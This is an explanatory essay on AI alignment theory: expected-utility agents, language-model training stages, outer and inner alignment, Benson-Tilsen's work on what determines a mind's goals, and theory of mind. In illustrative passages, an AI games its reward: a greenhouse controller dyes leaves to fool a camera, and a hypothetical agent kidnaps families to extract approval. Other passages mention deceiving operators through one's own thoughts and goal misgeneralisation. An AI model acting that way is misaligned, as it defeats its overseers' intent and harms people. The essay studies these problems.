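# Specifying the goals of an artificial mind: how much must be understood first

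## What does it mean to specify an agent's goals?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. A thermostat is a very simple agent, and a program that books flights or repairs software is a more complex one. Specifying an agent's goals means determining, from outside the agent, which outcomes it will use its abilities to bring about. This problem is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and it is now a practical one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that receive goals from their users in ordinary language and then plan, browse the web and operate a computer with limited human oversight.

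Problems often start when what people ask for differs from what they mean. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the machine started driving backwards. That mistake is easy to spot and fix. The problem is much harder when nobody notices the mismatch until a capable agent has acted on it, or when the designers state the right goal but the agent ends up with a different one.

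A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, by which an agent chooses its actions. An intention is a goal the agent is acting on. The specifier is whoever tries to set an agent's goals from outside, usually its designers. The term comes from *Fundamental Question* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2023), an essay on what determines the effects a mind has on the world. Specifiers want to produce agreeable intentions, which are those whose results people would endorse if they had full information and nobody had manipulated them. Both conditions are needed because an agent could win approval for a bad result by hiding it or by manipulating the people who judge it.

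A related idea is what Paul Christiano, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), called intent alignment. He had earlier defined it in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), simply as "alignment": an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better information would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An AI that tries to do what a malicious operator wants is also intent aligned, even though its intentions are not good.

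### The classical agent

The easiest agent to specify is an idealised one with three parts. A world-model predicts what each available action would lead to. A search goes through the actions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. For each action the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest sum:

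expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

This is the classical agent. It fits a definition of intelligence that Mitchell quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By Russell's definition, roughly, an entity is intelligent if it chooses actions it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived.

Imagine a classical agent in charge of a greenhouse with ten ailing plants and a camera that counts the green ones. It can water the plants, dye their leaves green, or do nothing. Its world-model makes these predictions:

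| Action | Healthy plants | Camera's count |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 with probability 0.8, 5 with probability 0.2 | the same as the number of healthy plants |
| Dye the leaves | 2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 |

If the utility function counts healthy plants, watering scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, doing nothing scores 4 and dyeing scores 2, so the controller chooses watering. If the utility function uses the camera's count instead, with the same world-model and search, watering still scores 9 and doing nothing 4, but dyeing scores 10, so the controller chooses dyeing.

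The second controller's beliefs about the world are accurate. It predicts that dyeing will leave two healthy plants, but this prediction doesn't affect its choice. Being better at gardening wouldn't change the choice either. If better irrigation raised the chance of a full recovery from 0.8 to 0.99, watering would score 9.95 on the camera's count, still below the 10 that dyeing guarantees. An owner who saw only the camera's feed would be delighted with the result, which is why people with full information must judge whether intentions are agreeable.

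Locking the dye in a cupboard would control only what the system does. Watering would then rank highest under either utility function, and the plants would do well, but the controller would still rank its plans by the camera's count. If it later got the chance to hang a photograph of ten green plants in front of the lens, it would. Changing the utility function to count healthy plants would change what the system is trying to do, and the owner would no longer need to lock the dye away.

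Christiano draws the same line in a note on terminology. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "control problem" for the problem of coping with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, for example by confining it in a secure box. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean avoiding that difference altogether.

Control may be enough for some purposes. In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith says that people would have "handled" the problem if they built superintelligent agents and avoided disaster, but could use them safely only on a narrow range of tasks or under very restrictive conditions. To have "solved" it, they must also be able to draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities safely, meaning they get the performance an AI would give if it were trying its best to do the task in the desired way. This does not require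 perfect motivation, but restricting what an AI can do does not make it perform as if it were trying its best.

The classical agent's goal is separate from the rest of the agent, so the specifier can replace it without changing anything else. Mitchell doubts that a general intelligence could work this way. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, values, a sense of self and a social setting, and that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intellect that has no goals until someone inserts them. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. Her evidence comes from humans, so it cannot show that every possible mind is built like that, and the greenhouse controller is a small counterexample. But it does give reason to doubt that a system's goals will be separate from its intelligence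 unless its designers make them so.

### How language models get their dispositions

Today's large language models have no visible place to enter a utility function. Such a model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are numbers called weights. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the network discovers during training the features it uses to represent its input. So there is no line of code reading "healthy plants" that someone could overwrite. A user can type a goal into the model's instructions, and the model will often pursue it, but whether and how it does so depends on dispositions that training has encoded in the weights.

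The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete training run in unusual detail. The initial phase for its model of 32 billion weights covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The whole pretraining stage, including two shorter phases on specialised text and long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which predicts text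 very well but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant with a particular character and rules. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a second common method, direct preference optimization, as fine-tuning the model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Ettinger and colleagues trained a base model of 32 billion weights in 47 days, then took about nine days to turn it into their first version that writes out a long train of reasoning before it answers. They later produced another version from the same kind of base that replies briefly and directly, and the two differ because of the further training each received. At this stage, developers mostly provide examples, and the learning process determines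 what the model takes from them.

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training. The model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score typically comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule assigns the score, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code.

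A reward resembles a utility function, but that does not make it the model's goal. The greenhouse controller uses its utility function every time it makes a decision, whereas the reward is part of the training process, and the model's outputs no longer depend on it once training is over. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this point and uses it to distinguish the purpose for which a system was optimised from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap, for example, has the purpose of keeping water in a bottle but has no goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people choose not to have children, because the objectives in human brains are not evolution's objective. Christiano also uses the comparison with evolution to warn against inferring a machine's motives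 from its training objective, and he concedes that nobody has a clear account of what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI system.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what the designers intend. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective the trained system comes to pursue. They define the inner problem only for systems that internally search through options and score them by an internally represented objective, and they allow that this problem might disappear if developers could prevent such systems from arising. Many people now use "inner alignment" more loosely, for the question of whether a trained system adopts the training objective at all.

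Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give an example of outer misalignment. A self-driving car should drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that objective as a formula, so developers may train the car to imitate human drivers instead. Humans roll through stop signs, so a good imitator will too. Rare hazards cause a worse problem. Suppose a hazard appears once in 100,000 examples and the model gives the correct swerve a probability of only one half. The extra loss on that example is about 0.69, which adds about 0.000007 to the average loss. A tiny improvement in predicting where drivers position themselves in a wide lane would outweigh this, so the more dangerous car would get the better score.

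In mathematics the gap can close, because a proof that passes a sound checker is a valid proof. For everything else, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with many separate requirements, each with its own test situations and pass mark, so that, for example, excellent routine driving cannot make up for failure on hazards. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend. Their notion of alignment also covers only performance, not what the system is trying to do, so a system could pass every requirement they sample for reasons its designers would not like.

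The inner question stays open even when the objective is right. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to head for doors or for red things, and training does not distinguish the two. The same can happen in the greenhouse if a controller is trained in a building with no dye and staff set the reward by inspecting the plants by hand. A system that pursues healthy plants and one that pursues a high camera reading will both water the plants and earn an average of 9, so the reward, though correct, does not favour one over the other. The two systems behave differently once somebody leaves a bottle of dye on the bench, because dye can raise the camera reading without making the plants healthier. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a trained system competently pursues the wrong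 goal in a new situation.

Progress on one half of the problem does not always help with the whole. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes reinforcement learning that works too well, fitting an agent's motivations so closely to the reward that the agent exploits every error in it. If human approval is part of the reward, such an agent might kidnap people's families to extract it. Similarly, a controller rewarded for the camera's count would endanger the plants more if it adopted that objective more faithfully.

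To specify a classical agent's goal, a person needs to know only that the search ranks actions solely by the utility function and that some quantity in the world-model stands for healthy plants. Neither fact is available for a system trained on trillions of tokens. Benson-Tilsen grants that a specifier could do without them by running the system, observing all its effects, adjusting it and starting again as often as necessary, but nobody can do this with an agent whose effects are large and hard to undo. He concludes that people must learn what determines a mind's effects (what he calls its determiners) before they can create powerful minds with effects of their choosing. Developers who rely on training are betting that they can get a mind to adopt the goal they state while knowing less about it than this.

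## What inside a mind determines its effects on the world?

Benson-Tilsen's April 2023 essay is about one question, which he rewrites more than twenty times, starting with "What determines the effects of a mind?" He calls the question slippery because people who try to answer it tend to answer a similar but easier one instead. So he spends most of the essay clarifying what the words mean and rejecting answers that are true but useless.

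A mind's effects are the differences between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without that mind. Benson-Tilsen wants to know what determines the direction of a mind's ultimate effects, not their size. For example, if the greenhouse controller from the previous section drains its water tank on Monday and refills it on Tuesday, the empty tank is only a step towards some other effect. By "mind" he means anything that has large effects in the same way that humanity came to reshape the Earth. This excludes bombs, which have large effects for their size but produce them differently. He deliberately leaves open how minds work and doesn't assume that they contain a search or a utility function.

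### Three answers that don't help

All of a mind's neurons or transistors, together with everything it has experienced, determine its effects, but listing them doesn't give people a useful explanation. If somebody asks why you moved your hand like that, they want to hear that you were trying to snap your fingers. A list of which neurons fired won't tell them, even though a superintelligence could work out the answer from it. Similarly, giving someone a computer doesn't show them where in it the addition happens. Anyone with a complete copy of a language model's weights has this sort of answer, and still can't tell which weights to change to get a different goal.

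Benson-Tilsen therefore drops physical causes and looks for elements that make a difference, meaning parts of the mind that would change its effects if they were different. But in a mind where everything influences everything else a little, every part qualifies a little, and only the whole mind qualifies completely. That answer is also correct, but anyone trying to specify the mind's goals would still have to work on the entire mind.

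The remaining easy answer is trial and error, which works only where people can check all of a mind's effects. They rarely can, even for simple software. A program that sorts lists of ten 32-bit numbers has 2^320 possible inputs (about 2 × 10^96), too many to test. Programmers trust sorting programs because they understand why the method works.

### What a useful determiner would be like

The specifier needs a part or property of the mind that is both compact, meaning much smaller than the mind, and comprehensive, meaning that once it is in place, the mind's other details make little difference to the outcome. The greenhouse controller's utility function has both properties. If the controller chooses among its three actions once a day, it has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, courses of action over twenty days. Given what the controller knows about plants, a one-line utility function about healthy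 plants or camera readings determines which course it follows. The locked dye cupboard is compact but not comprehensive, because it rules out one plan without changing how the controller ranks the others. Benson-Tilsen expects that whatever organises the mind's planning will eventually prevail over anything that directly fixes particular actions, because a fixed rule can't block every way around it.

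The specifier must also be able to tell that the element does this job. In his June 2023 sequel, *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, Benson-Tilsen imagines an agent whose utility function is encrypted. The agent can decrypt the function and act on it, but an outsider can't predict or choose what the agent will bring about without first learning how the decryption works.

Finding what determines a mind's effects doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Suppose researchers discovered that a pattern spread over a billion weights determined a model's goal, but every attempt to change the pattern also wrecked the model's knowledge of gardening. They still couldn't specify a goal, because the pattern wouldn't be what Benson-Tilsen calls "wieldy".

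Benson-Tilsen also wants the determiner to be in terms that the specifier cares about. Weights, neurons and probability distributions probably don't qualify, since they aren't the kind of thing people care about. For example, the owner of a greenhouse cares about plants, but may not have decided how many ailing orchids one thriving lemon tree makes up for. If the owner could instruct the greenhouse's controller only by typing in an exchange rate, the owner would have to cut that deliberation short. Benson-Tilsen would like a channel broad enough to carry the deliberation itself into the mind.

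The last requirement, that the determiner keep working in a mind that grows mostly by its own efforts, is the hardest to meet. Benson-Tilsen calls it a shell game to reply that a manufactured mind poses no difficulty because its manufacturer specifies everything about it. If the designers govern the mind in every detail, it can't discover anything they don't already know, and they have lost most of the reason for building it. If it does make its own discoveries, pointing to the manufacturer doesn't explain what those discoveries will be used for. A controller that invents a new kind of irrigation, and then a new way of planning, will contain a great deal that nobody put there, and the specifier wants something that still decides the outcome after those changes.

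None of this requires the determiner to be an object, like a box with a utility function in it. Benson-Tilsen suggests it could be a virtue the mind holds to, a criterion it acts by, a set of self-reinforcing tendencies, or a procedure resembling a parliamentary debate. He also allows that some minds may contain nothing compact that determines their effects. He hopes otherwise because ordinary talk of values and intentions and the formal study of decisions both seem to presuppose that such a thing is natural, which is a fairly weak reason. His main example of a mind that would meet most of the requirements is the idealised classical agent, but nobody has built a powerful one.

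### What makes a goal a goal

By June, Benson-Tilsen thought he had asked for the wrong thing. He had been looking for a part that someone outside could use to steer the mind, as a rudder steers a boat, but a rudder works only when the boat is moving through water. Talk of putting a goal into an agent suggests that the agent has a place for one, and he now wanted to know what the rest of the agent must be like for that place to exist. He coined three words from Greek roots for the parts of an answer.

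The telopheme, or "goal-sayer", is the thing inside a mind that determines its effects on the world. For an all-powerful classical agent it is the utility function, which he thinks may meet the requirements of the earlier essay. The utility function is short compared with the behaviour it produces, and the agent's structure makes it plain that the highest-scoring world will come about. People can use it only if human descriptions of possible worlds can be faithfully translated into the agent's own, which he calls a "big if".

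The telophore, or "goal-bearer", is the smallest set of supporting elements that makes the telopheme work as a goal. Without it, Benson-Tilsen says, a telopheme is just an inscription on a box labelled "utility function". If a greenhouse owner saved the words "maximise healthy plants" in a file on the controller's disk, but no program ever read the file, the words would not affect the plants.

Benson-Tilsen argues that the specifier of a classical agent's goal can be sure what the goal would do without learning everything the agent knows. The specifier needs to know that the agent's world-model correctly predicts the results of actions, and can know this from how the agent learns, without looking at what it has learned. Much more at first seems necessary, because the supporting structure appears to be everything in the agent apart from its utility function, including the whole world-model.

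A small calculation shows how. Suppose the controller is considering two hypotheses about wilted plants. On hypothesis A, watering revives a plant with probability 0.8, and on hypothesis B with probability 0.4. It starts out with no preference between them and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to what it observed. A revived plant multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A plant that stays wilted multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. If A is true, about 16 plants out of 20 will revive, which makes the odds

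2^16 × (1/3)^4 = 65,536 / 81 ≈ 809 to 1 in favour of A.

A person who has never seen the controller's records, but knows how it updates, can therefore be confident that it will come to believe the truth about watering. The argument works only if the agent considers the true hypothesis or one close to it, so Benson-Tilsen's agent starts with a very general set. He adds that the agent learns only about things that leave evidence, and he sets aside an exotic failure in which one of the hypotheses begins to act as an agent itself and takes over. He compares this to trusting a theorem prover. We can know that its conclusions follow from the axioms without knowing what the conclusions are.

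The supporting structure must also be large enough for the agent to turn its goal into effects, which a decision rule can't do without a world-model. The structure can extend outside the machine. If a person can modify an AI however they like, an explanation of why its goal remains in force has to include the person who looked at the goal and left it unchanged.

### The agent that rewrites its own decision rule

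Benson-Tilsen's third term is telotect, or "goal-maker", which covers everything that causes a mind to end up with its particular goal and supporting structure. Biological evolution is part of the human telotect. By the same reasoning, a language model's training is part of the model's telotect, even if nothing from the training objective survives in the model.

His best example is an agent that starts out with causal decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever action causes the best results. He doesn't explain how such an agent could reason its way into abandoning the rule, but a standard puzzle called Newcomb's problem provides a case. An agent that wants money faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so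 taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor expected. An agent following causal decision theory therefore takes both.

Now suppose the agent learns about this the day before the predictor examines it and can rewrite its own decision rule. The predictor is right 99% of the time. If the agent leaves its rule alone, it will take both boxes and can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. If it rewrites the rule so that it will take only the opaque box, it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite, because rewriting the rule today causes the predictor to fill the box tomorrow. Benson-Tilsen calls the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT".

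The agent wanted money before the change and still wants it afterwards, so its telopheme has survived, but its causal decision theory has not. Benson-Tilsen concludes that causal decision theory was never the supporting structure for the agent's lasting goal. It belongs to the telotect, because the agent used it to choose what replaced it. For someone specifying a mind's goals, this means that a part can be central to how the mind works today and still be temporary. One way to find the parts that can carry a goal is to look at which parts the mind would change by its own reasoning, and Benson-Tilsen sees work on clarifying decision theory as an attempt to isolate the parts that can. In his metaphor, the telotect climbs a ladder to the telophore and then kicks the ladder away. Once the telophore is in place, the mind would want the same thing even if it had got there by a different route.

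### Doubts about the scheme

Benson-Tilsen says that humans don't have a telopheme, "at least not yet", and that other minds people encounter may not have one either, at least at first. This is a large concession, because humanity is his own standard for what counts as a mind. It is also why he became interested in the telotect. If a mind has no finished goal to read or replace, the specifier has to understand the process that will eventually produce one.

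He suspected that nearly all minds have a telophore, a structure that holds up the mind's goal. His example was someone who has a drive to protect their children but doesn't have any yet. Having a child fills in the blank. In a later note on the essay, he withdrew this description and preferred to say that the supporting structure is itself a kind of preference, such as a preference for having coherent preferences or for filling in the blanks in certain ways. That would make the structure partly something the mind wants, rather than only a support for the goal.

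The same trouble comes up when a mind changes its understanding of what the world contains and has to decide what its old goals mean in the new terms. Benson-Tilsen first assigned the rules for deciding this to the telotect, but later thought they had to count as part of the telopheme. He added that these rules may draw on the entire mind and be impossible to state separately, in which case "the telopheme idea is just confused".

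A commenter on the essay raised a related point, using examples such as democracy, freedom and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). Someone who wants decisions to be made by a fair vote has a goal about how people decide, so it is hard to separate the goal from the structure that carries it out. Benson-Tilsen replied that this showed his concepts, as he had laid them out, "don't really work". Liking a process or a way of being is as much a value as liking an outcome.

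In the same exchange he offered a passage from unfinished work about picking blueberries. He wonders whether the value he places on blueberries is located in his hands, in his visual system, which has adapted to finding them, or in something deeper. His hands and visual system may be more than equipment for getting blueberries, because to like blueberries he has to know what they are, and he knows that by interacting with them. Different hands would have worked as well, but he needed some way to interact with them. If this is right, even a simple human value has no sharp boundary.

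The distinction between a goal and what makes it a goal still explains why writing a goal down isn't enough, and why a specifier can sometimes rely on a mind's knowledge without sharing it. There is less reason to hope that the goal is a separate part that a specifier can edit, at least in minds like ours.

### Revising many concepts at once

In September 2023 Benson-Tilsen concluded more generally that people lack both the facts about what determines a mind's effects and the concepts needed to state them. People use words such as "wanting", "trying" and "goal" inconsistently or run several ideas together under them, and the formal substitutes capture only part of what the words were for. For example, we can dimly imagine a mind that regards itself as flawed, even in how it corrects its flaws, and so welcomes correction from outside. When he tries to express this idea with a utility function,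 it loses some of the properties that made it attractive.

Others report similar difficulties. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* describes "agent" as a slippery concept with no commonly accepted formal definition, and a co-author remarked a year later that they hadn't got much further with the questions it raised. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models. These would be the same type of thing as world-models, but would represent how the agent wants the world to be. He admits that the idea is unfinished because he doesn't know what a world-model is.

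Benson-Tilsen thinks it is sometimes right to stop using the troublesome words. He sees no promise in the plan of building an AI that doesn't experience anger, for example, so researchers lose nothing by dropping that plan. He thinks wanting is different because, as far as he can see, an AI will be extremely useful only if it selects actions for their results, and then something must determine which results it selects for. A theory that avoids the word "goal" will have to bring the same idea back under another name, probably in a worse form. He compares this to the old programmers' joke that every sufficiently complicated program in C or Fortran contains a slow, buggy version of half of the language Lisp.

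Such concepts are hard to fix one at a time because each depends on the others. Suppose we test a definition of "corrigible" against the statement that a corrigible agent doesn't optimise to deceive its operators. We then need to know what "optimise" means. A natural answer is that optimising means steering the world into a small set of possible states, so we also need to know what "the world" includes. It must include the agent's own thoughts, because operators may be inspecting them, and the agent could deceive the operators by thinking differently. Benson-Tilsen says that inquiries like this either end in gridlock or stop as soon as the old concepts have stretched far enough to give a local answer. He also suspects that some improvements require several concepts to change together, because changing only one would make things worse.

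He proposes what he calls a hermeneutic net, after hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Researchers would analyse all the relevant concepts in parallel. For each, they would first collect clear examples, clear non-examples and awkward cases. For "trying", a person looking for their keys is a clear example, a falling rock is a clear non-example, and a thermostat is an awkward case. They would set out the intuitions and formal definitions, and look for cases where these disagree. Then they would list the claims in which the concept appears and ask what it would have to mean for those claims to be true, where it has to play incompatible roles, and whether they could do without it. The aim at this stage is to prepare each concept for use in analysing related ones rather than to finish analysing it.

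New concepts are supposed to come from repeated attempts to describe the same cases. Benson-Tilsen compares this to learning chess. A beginner has to follow a long explanation of which pawn protects which, and what happens when one is captured, until they can understand it all as the single idea of undermining a pawn chain. After each change, the researchers restate the earlier examples and claims in the new terms, which may require them to revise something else.

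He presents this as an untested conjecture, "just the obvious thing to try", and lists reasons why it might fail. Generating ideas is of little use without good judgement about which to discard. Investigators can get stuck disputing whether words mean anything at all. Many parts of a mind make sense only in the context of a whole mind, which nobody fully understands yet, and people tend to fill that gap by silently assuming that the other mind works like their own. By 2026 he had continued the project in several essays on the concept of value, though he had also left alignment research. He gives no worked case in which the net produced a concept that let someone specify something. The project is still a research plan, and he has developed it less than his argument that such a plan is needed.

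### Are we confused about agency?

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of agents that grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, often say "We are confused about agency". In 2026 one of them objected to the phrase in a post of the same title. The researcher thinks people use it partly to show that they belong to the field, and is about 65% confident that it wrongly describes what people know.

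The sceptic says that being confused is worse than being ignorant or uncertain, because it means lacking even the right concepts to start with. But statistics, economics, game theory, decision theory and learning theory all study agency, and they share powerful ideas such as probability. It is very hard for one person to know all these fields well enough to see how they fit together, and the sceptic doesn't claim to yet. Showing that everybody is confused would take serious scholarship. Agency may be intricate without being confusing, more like biological life, with some general principles, some hard limits and a great variety of mechanisms.

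Benson-Tilsen answered in the comments that a large literature proves little, because someone could have said the same about biology before Darwin. After Linnaeus classified the species, a naturalist could easily have felt that the confusion was over. Even a biologist in 1900 didn't know about gene regulatory networks, the systems of genes that switch one another on and off, and so lacked a basic idea about how living things work. The sceptic suspected that the present understanding of agency was more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted not knowing the history well enough to be sure. Benson-Tilsen said that he had searched several fields for useful ideas and found little. He acknowledged that this was one person's search, and the sceptic hasn't finished the unified picture either, so both are relying mostly on informed impressions.

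Another argument in the comments concerned expected utility, the rule that defines the classical agent. One commenter said that the theory is a working paradigm with anomalies, as physics was before Einstein, and that researchers should follow the anomalies to a better one. The sceptic replied that the theory works well for ideal agents, but that agents with limited time and memory may need different models for different purposes, and nothing guarantees that a single elegant theory exists. In the sceptic's view, AI safety is an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. Someone answered that, if so, the field is at about the stage of the rocket equation, and added that a good theory of limited agents should become the ideal theory as the limits are removed. The sceptic rightly pointed out that this describes what such a theory would look like without showing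 that one exists.

The sceptic raised the same doubt about Benson-Tilsen's fundamental question. The questions of what determines how an embryo develops or where an ecosystem is heading don't seem to have clean general answers, and Benson-Tilsen had written that there may be none for minds. A theory of agents also has no obvious place to stop, because agents invent theories, which then become part of how agents work. In *Meta-theory of rationality*, the series of posts that includes the essay, the sceptic asks which concepts belong in the core design of an intelligent system and which the system should discover for itself.

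Benson-Tilsen conceded that no answer to the question covers every possible mind, but he thought embryos and ecosystems were poor comparisons. An embryo carries out many narrow adaptations, and if something knocks it off course, it won't correct its course. An ecosystem is even less able to do so, whereas a mind can aim itself. That fairly describes a person who misses a train and takes the bus instead. It is less obvious that people hold a course through decades of changing their minds, and ultimate effects depend on the long run.

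The sceptic's most concrete objection is to Benson-Tilsen's April 2023 claim that designing a mind with specifiable effects is "out of order" until people understand what determines the effects of minds in general. Building one thing that works predictably is often easier than telling whether an arbitrary thing works. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. This doesn't bother programmers much, because they can write programs whose behaviour they can check, such as a loop that counts to ten and stops. Benson-Tilsen agreed that his statement, as the sceptic read it, was false, and that a designer may not need to understand all or even most minds. He stood by the weaker claim that designing one mind requires understanding minds somewhat more generally, but said he didn't know how much more.

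The objection defeats the general claim, but it helps today's developers less than it might seem to. They train a language model rather than writing it line by line with a proof in mind, so they then have to examine something much closer to an arbitrary program. To benefit from the sceptic's argument, they would have to build their systems differently or find a form of training that yields systems they can check. The sceptic also grants that even agents designed from theory tend to become opaque as they run, but considers this a problem of communication between people and machines, not confusion about agency.

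Later in the exchange, the two positions moved closer. The sceptic thought that one person could build a unified picture of agency that explains it about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called that a low bar, and the sceptic agreed that it was not nearly enough for alignment. The sceptic also accepted that people lack the concepts they need for alignment, but preferred to say only that we are confused about AI alignment. Benson-Tilsen objected that this narrower wording suggests we understand agents and their goals well enough as long as we don't try to change the goals. He thinks we don't understand them well enough even then.

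They still disagreed about what to work on. The sceptic would work directly on particular problems, such as how one system can reliably allow another to correct it, or how a powerful learner can store its knowledge in a form that people can read. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this can succeed by itself, because a mind that revises itself may discard whatever part the researchers studied, and they would need to understand minds to know which parts will last. The example of the agent that gives up causal decision theory partly supports him, since anyone who had studied its original decision rule would have studied something that the agent was about to replace. But researchers could see this by analysing one kind of agent, without a theory of minds in general.

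## How far does understanding our own minds take us?

People set the goals of other minds fairly well without a theory of how minds work. A greenhouse owner can explain a new gardener's job in a few sentences, and parents bring up honest children without knowing how the brain makes someone care about honesty. If a theory of agents is a long way off, perhaps our everyday familiarity with minds could take its place.

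Someone specifying an agent's goals would need to understand human minds in two ways. They have to know what people want, because the agent is meant to act on it. They also have to imagine what it would be for the agent to want the same thing, and human wanting is the only kind anyone knows from the inside. A person can know what they want without understanding what wanting involves. An orchid grower, for example, may know exactly how she wants her orchids kept and have no idea what goes on in her head when she wants it.

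### Understanding by shared context

*Gemini modeling* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) describes a woman called Alice who usually eats Cheerios in the morning. One day she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices some green bananas on the counter, and fetches a bowl, milk and the Cheerios. Most people can work out what happened. Alice thought the cereal had run out, inferred from the bananas that Bob had been to the shop, and concluded that there would be Cheerios in the cupboard.

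We reach this explanation by using the belief "there are Cheerios in the cupboard" ourselves. Our version of the belief works in us as Alice's works in her. It gives us a reason to go to the cupboard, and we would give it up if we found the box empty. Benson-Tilsen calls this gemini modeling, from the Latin for "twins", and a plainer name is understanding by shared context. A thought in one mind has a twin in another, and the twin has the same implications because the two minds are otherwise similar enough.

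His simplest example is a coffee cup. A cup means much the same to one person as to another, so we can make sense of what other people do with cups. That meaning includes a lot that nobody explains to a guest, such as that the cup may be hot and that the host will want it back.

We understand a tree differently from how we understand Alice's belief. To predict where the tree will fall, we think about its height and lean, but nothing in our heads plays the role that the wood's weight plays in the tree. We have to look at the tree again to learn more about it, whereas we can keep working out what follows from Alice's belief without watching her any further.

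Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how people read each other's minds. From the 1960s they widely assumed that people use a body of general knowledge, known as folk psychology, whose central principle is that beliefs and desires cause actions. On this view, we predict what Alice will do from generalisations, such as that people who want cereal and believe it is in the cupboard will go to the cupboard. According to simulation theory, we instead use our own minds as a model. We pretend to have Alice's beliefs and desires, use our ordinary decision-making to decide what to do, and expect her to do it, without acting on the decision ourselves. We don't need to know how decision-making works to do this, just as an engineer can test a wing in a wind tunnel without solving the equations for the airflow. *Understanding Other Conscious Minds* reports that the dominant view is now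 that people do both, and argues that simulation gives the deeper understanding of what another person is experiencing.

Understanding by shared context overlaps with simulation. The nearest thing to simulation in Benson-Tilsen's scheme is empathic modeling, his term for adjusting yourself until you would behave as the other person does. You can do an impression of a silly friend by becoming sillier, without sharing any particular thought with them. Sharing a thought with Alice doesn't require having similar tastes and skills to hers. Co-reasoning, the philosopher Jane Heal's term for following another person's thinking by reasoning about the same subject, seems closer to understanding by shared context, and other philosophers often class it as a form of simulation. Simulation theory describes a procedure, while Benson-Tilsen is more interested in what any such procedure needs in order to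 succeed.

People can have a mental ability without being able to describe how it works. If you ask someone for their mother's maiden name, they can answer at once, but if you ask how they found it, they will probably say that it just came to them. Benson-Tilsen applies this distinction to what he calls the generators of a mind, the mostly unexplained processes that give it its general abilities. Two people who share a generator can follow each other's thinking in new situations, even if neither can say how the generator works. Not knowing how it works would be a much bigger problem for someone who had to build one, unless people could learn this by introspection.

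### How well do people know their own motives?

The psychology paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often can't tell what influenced them. In one study, disguised as a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also strongly favoured the one on the right.

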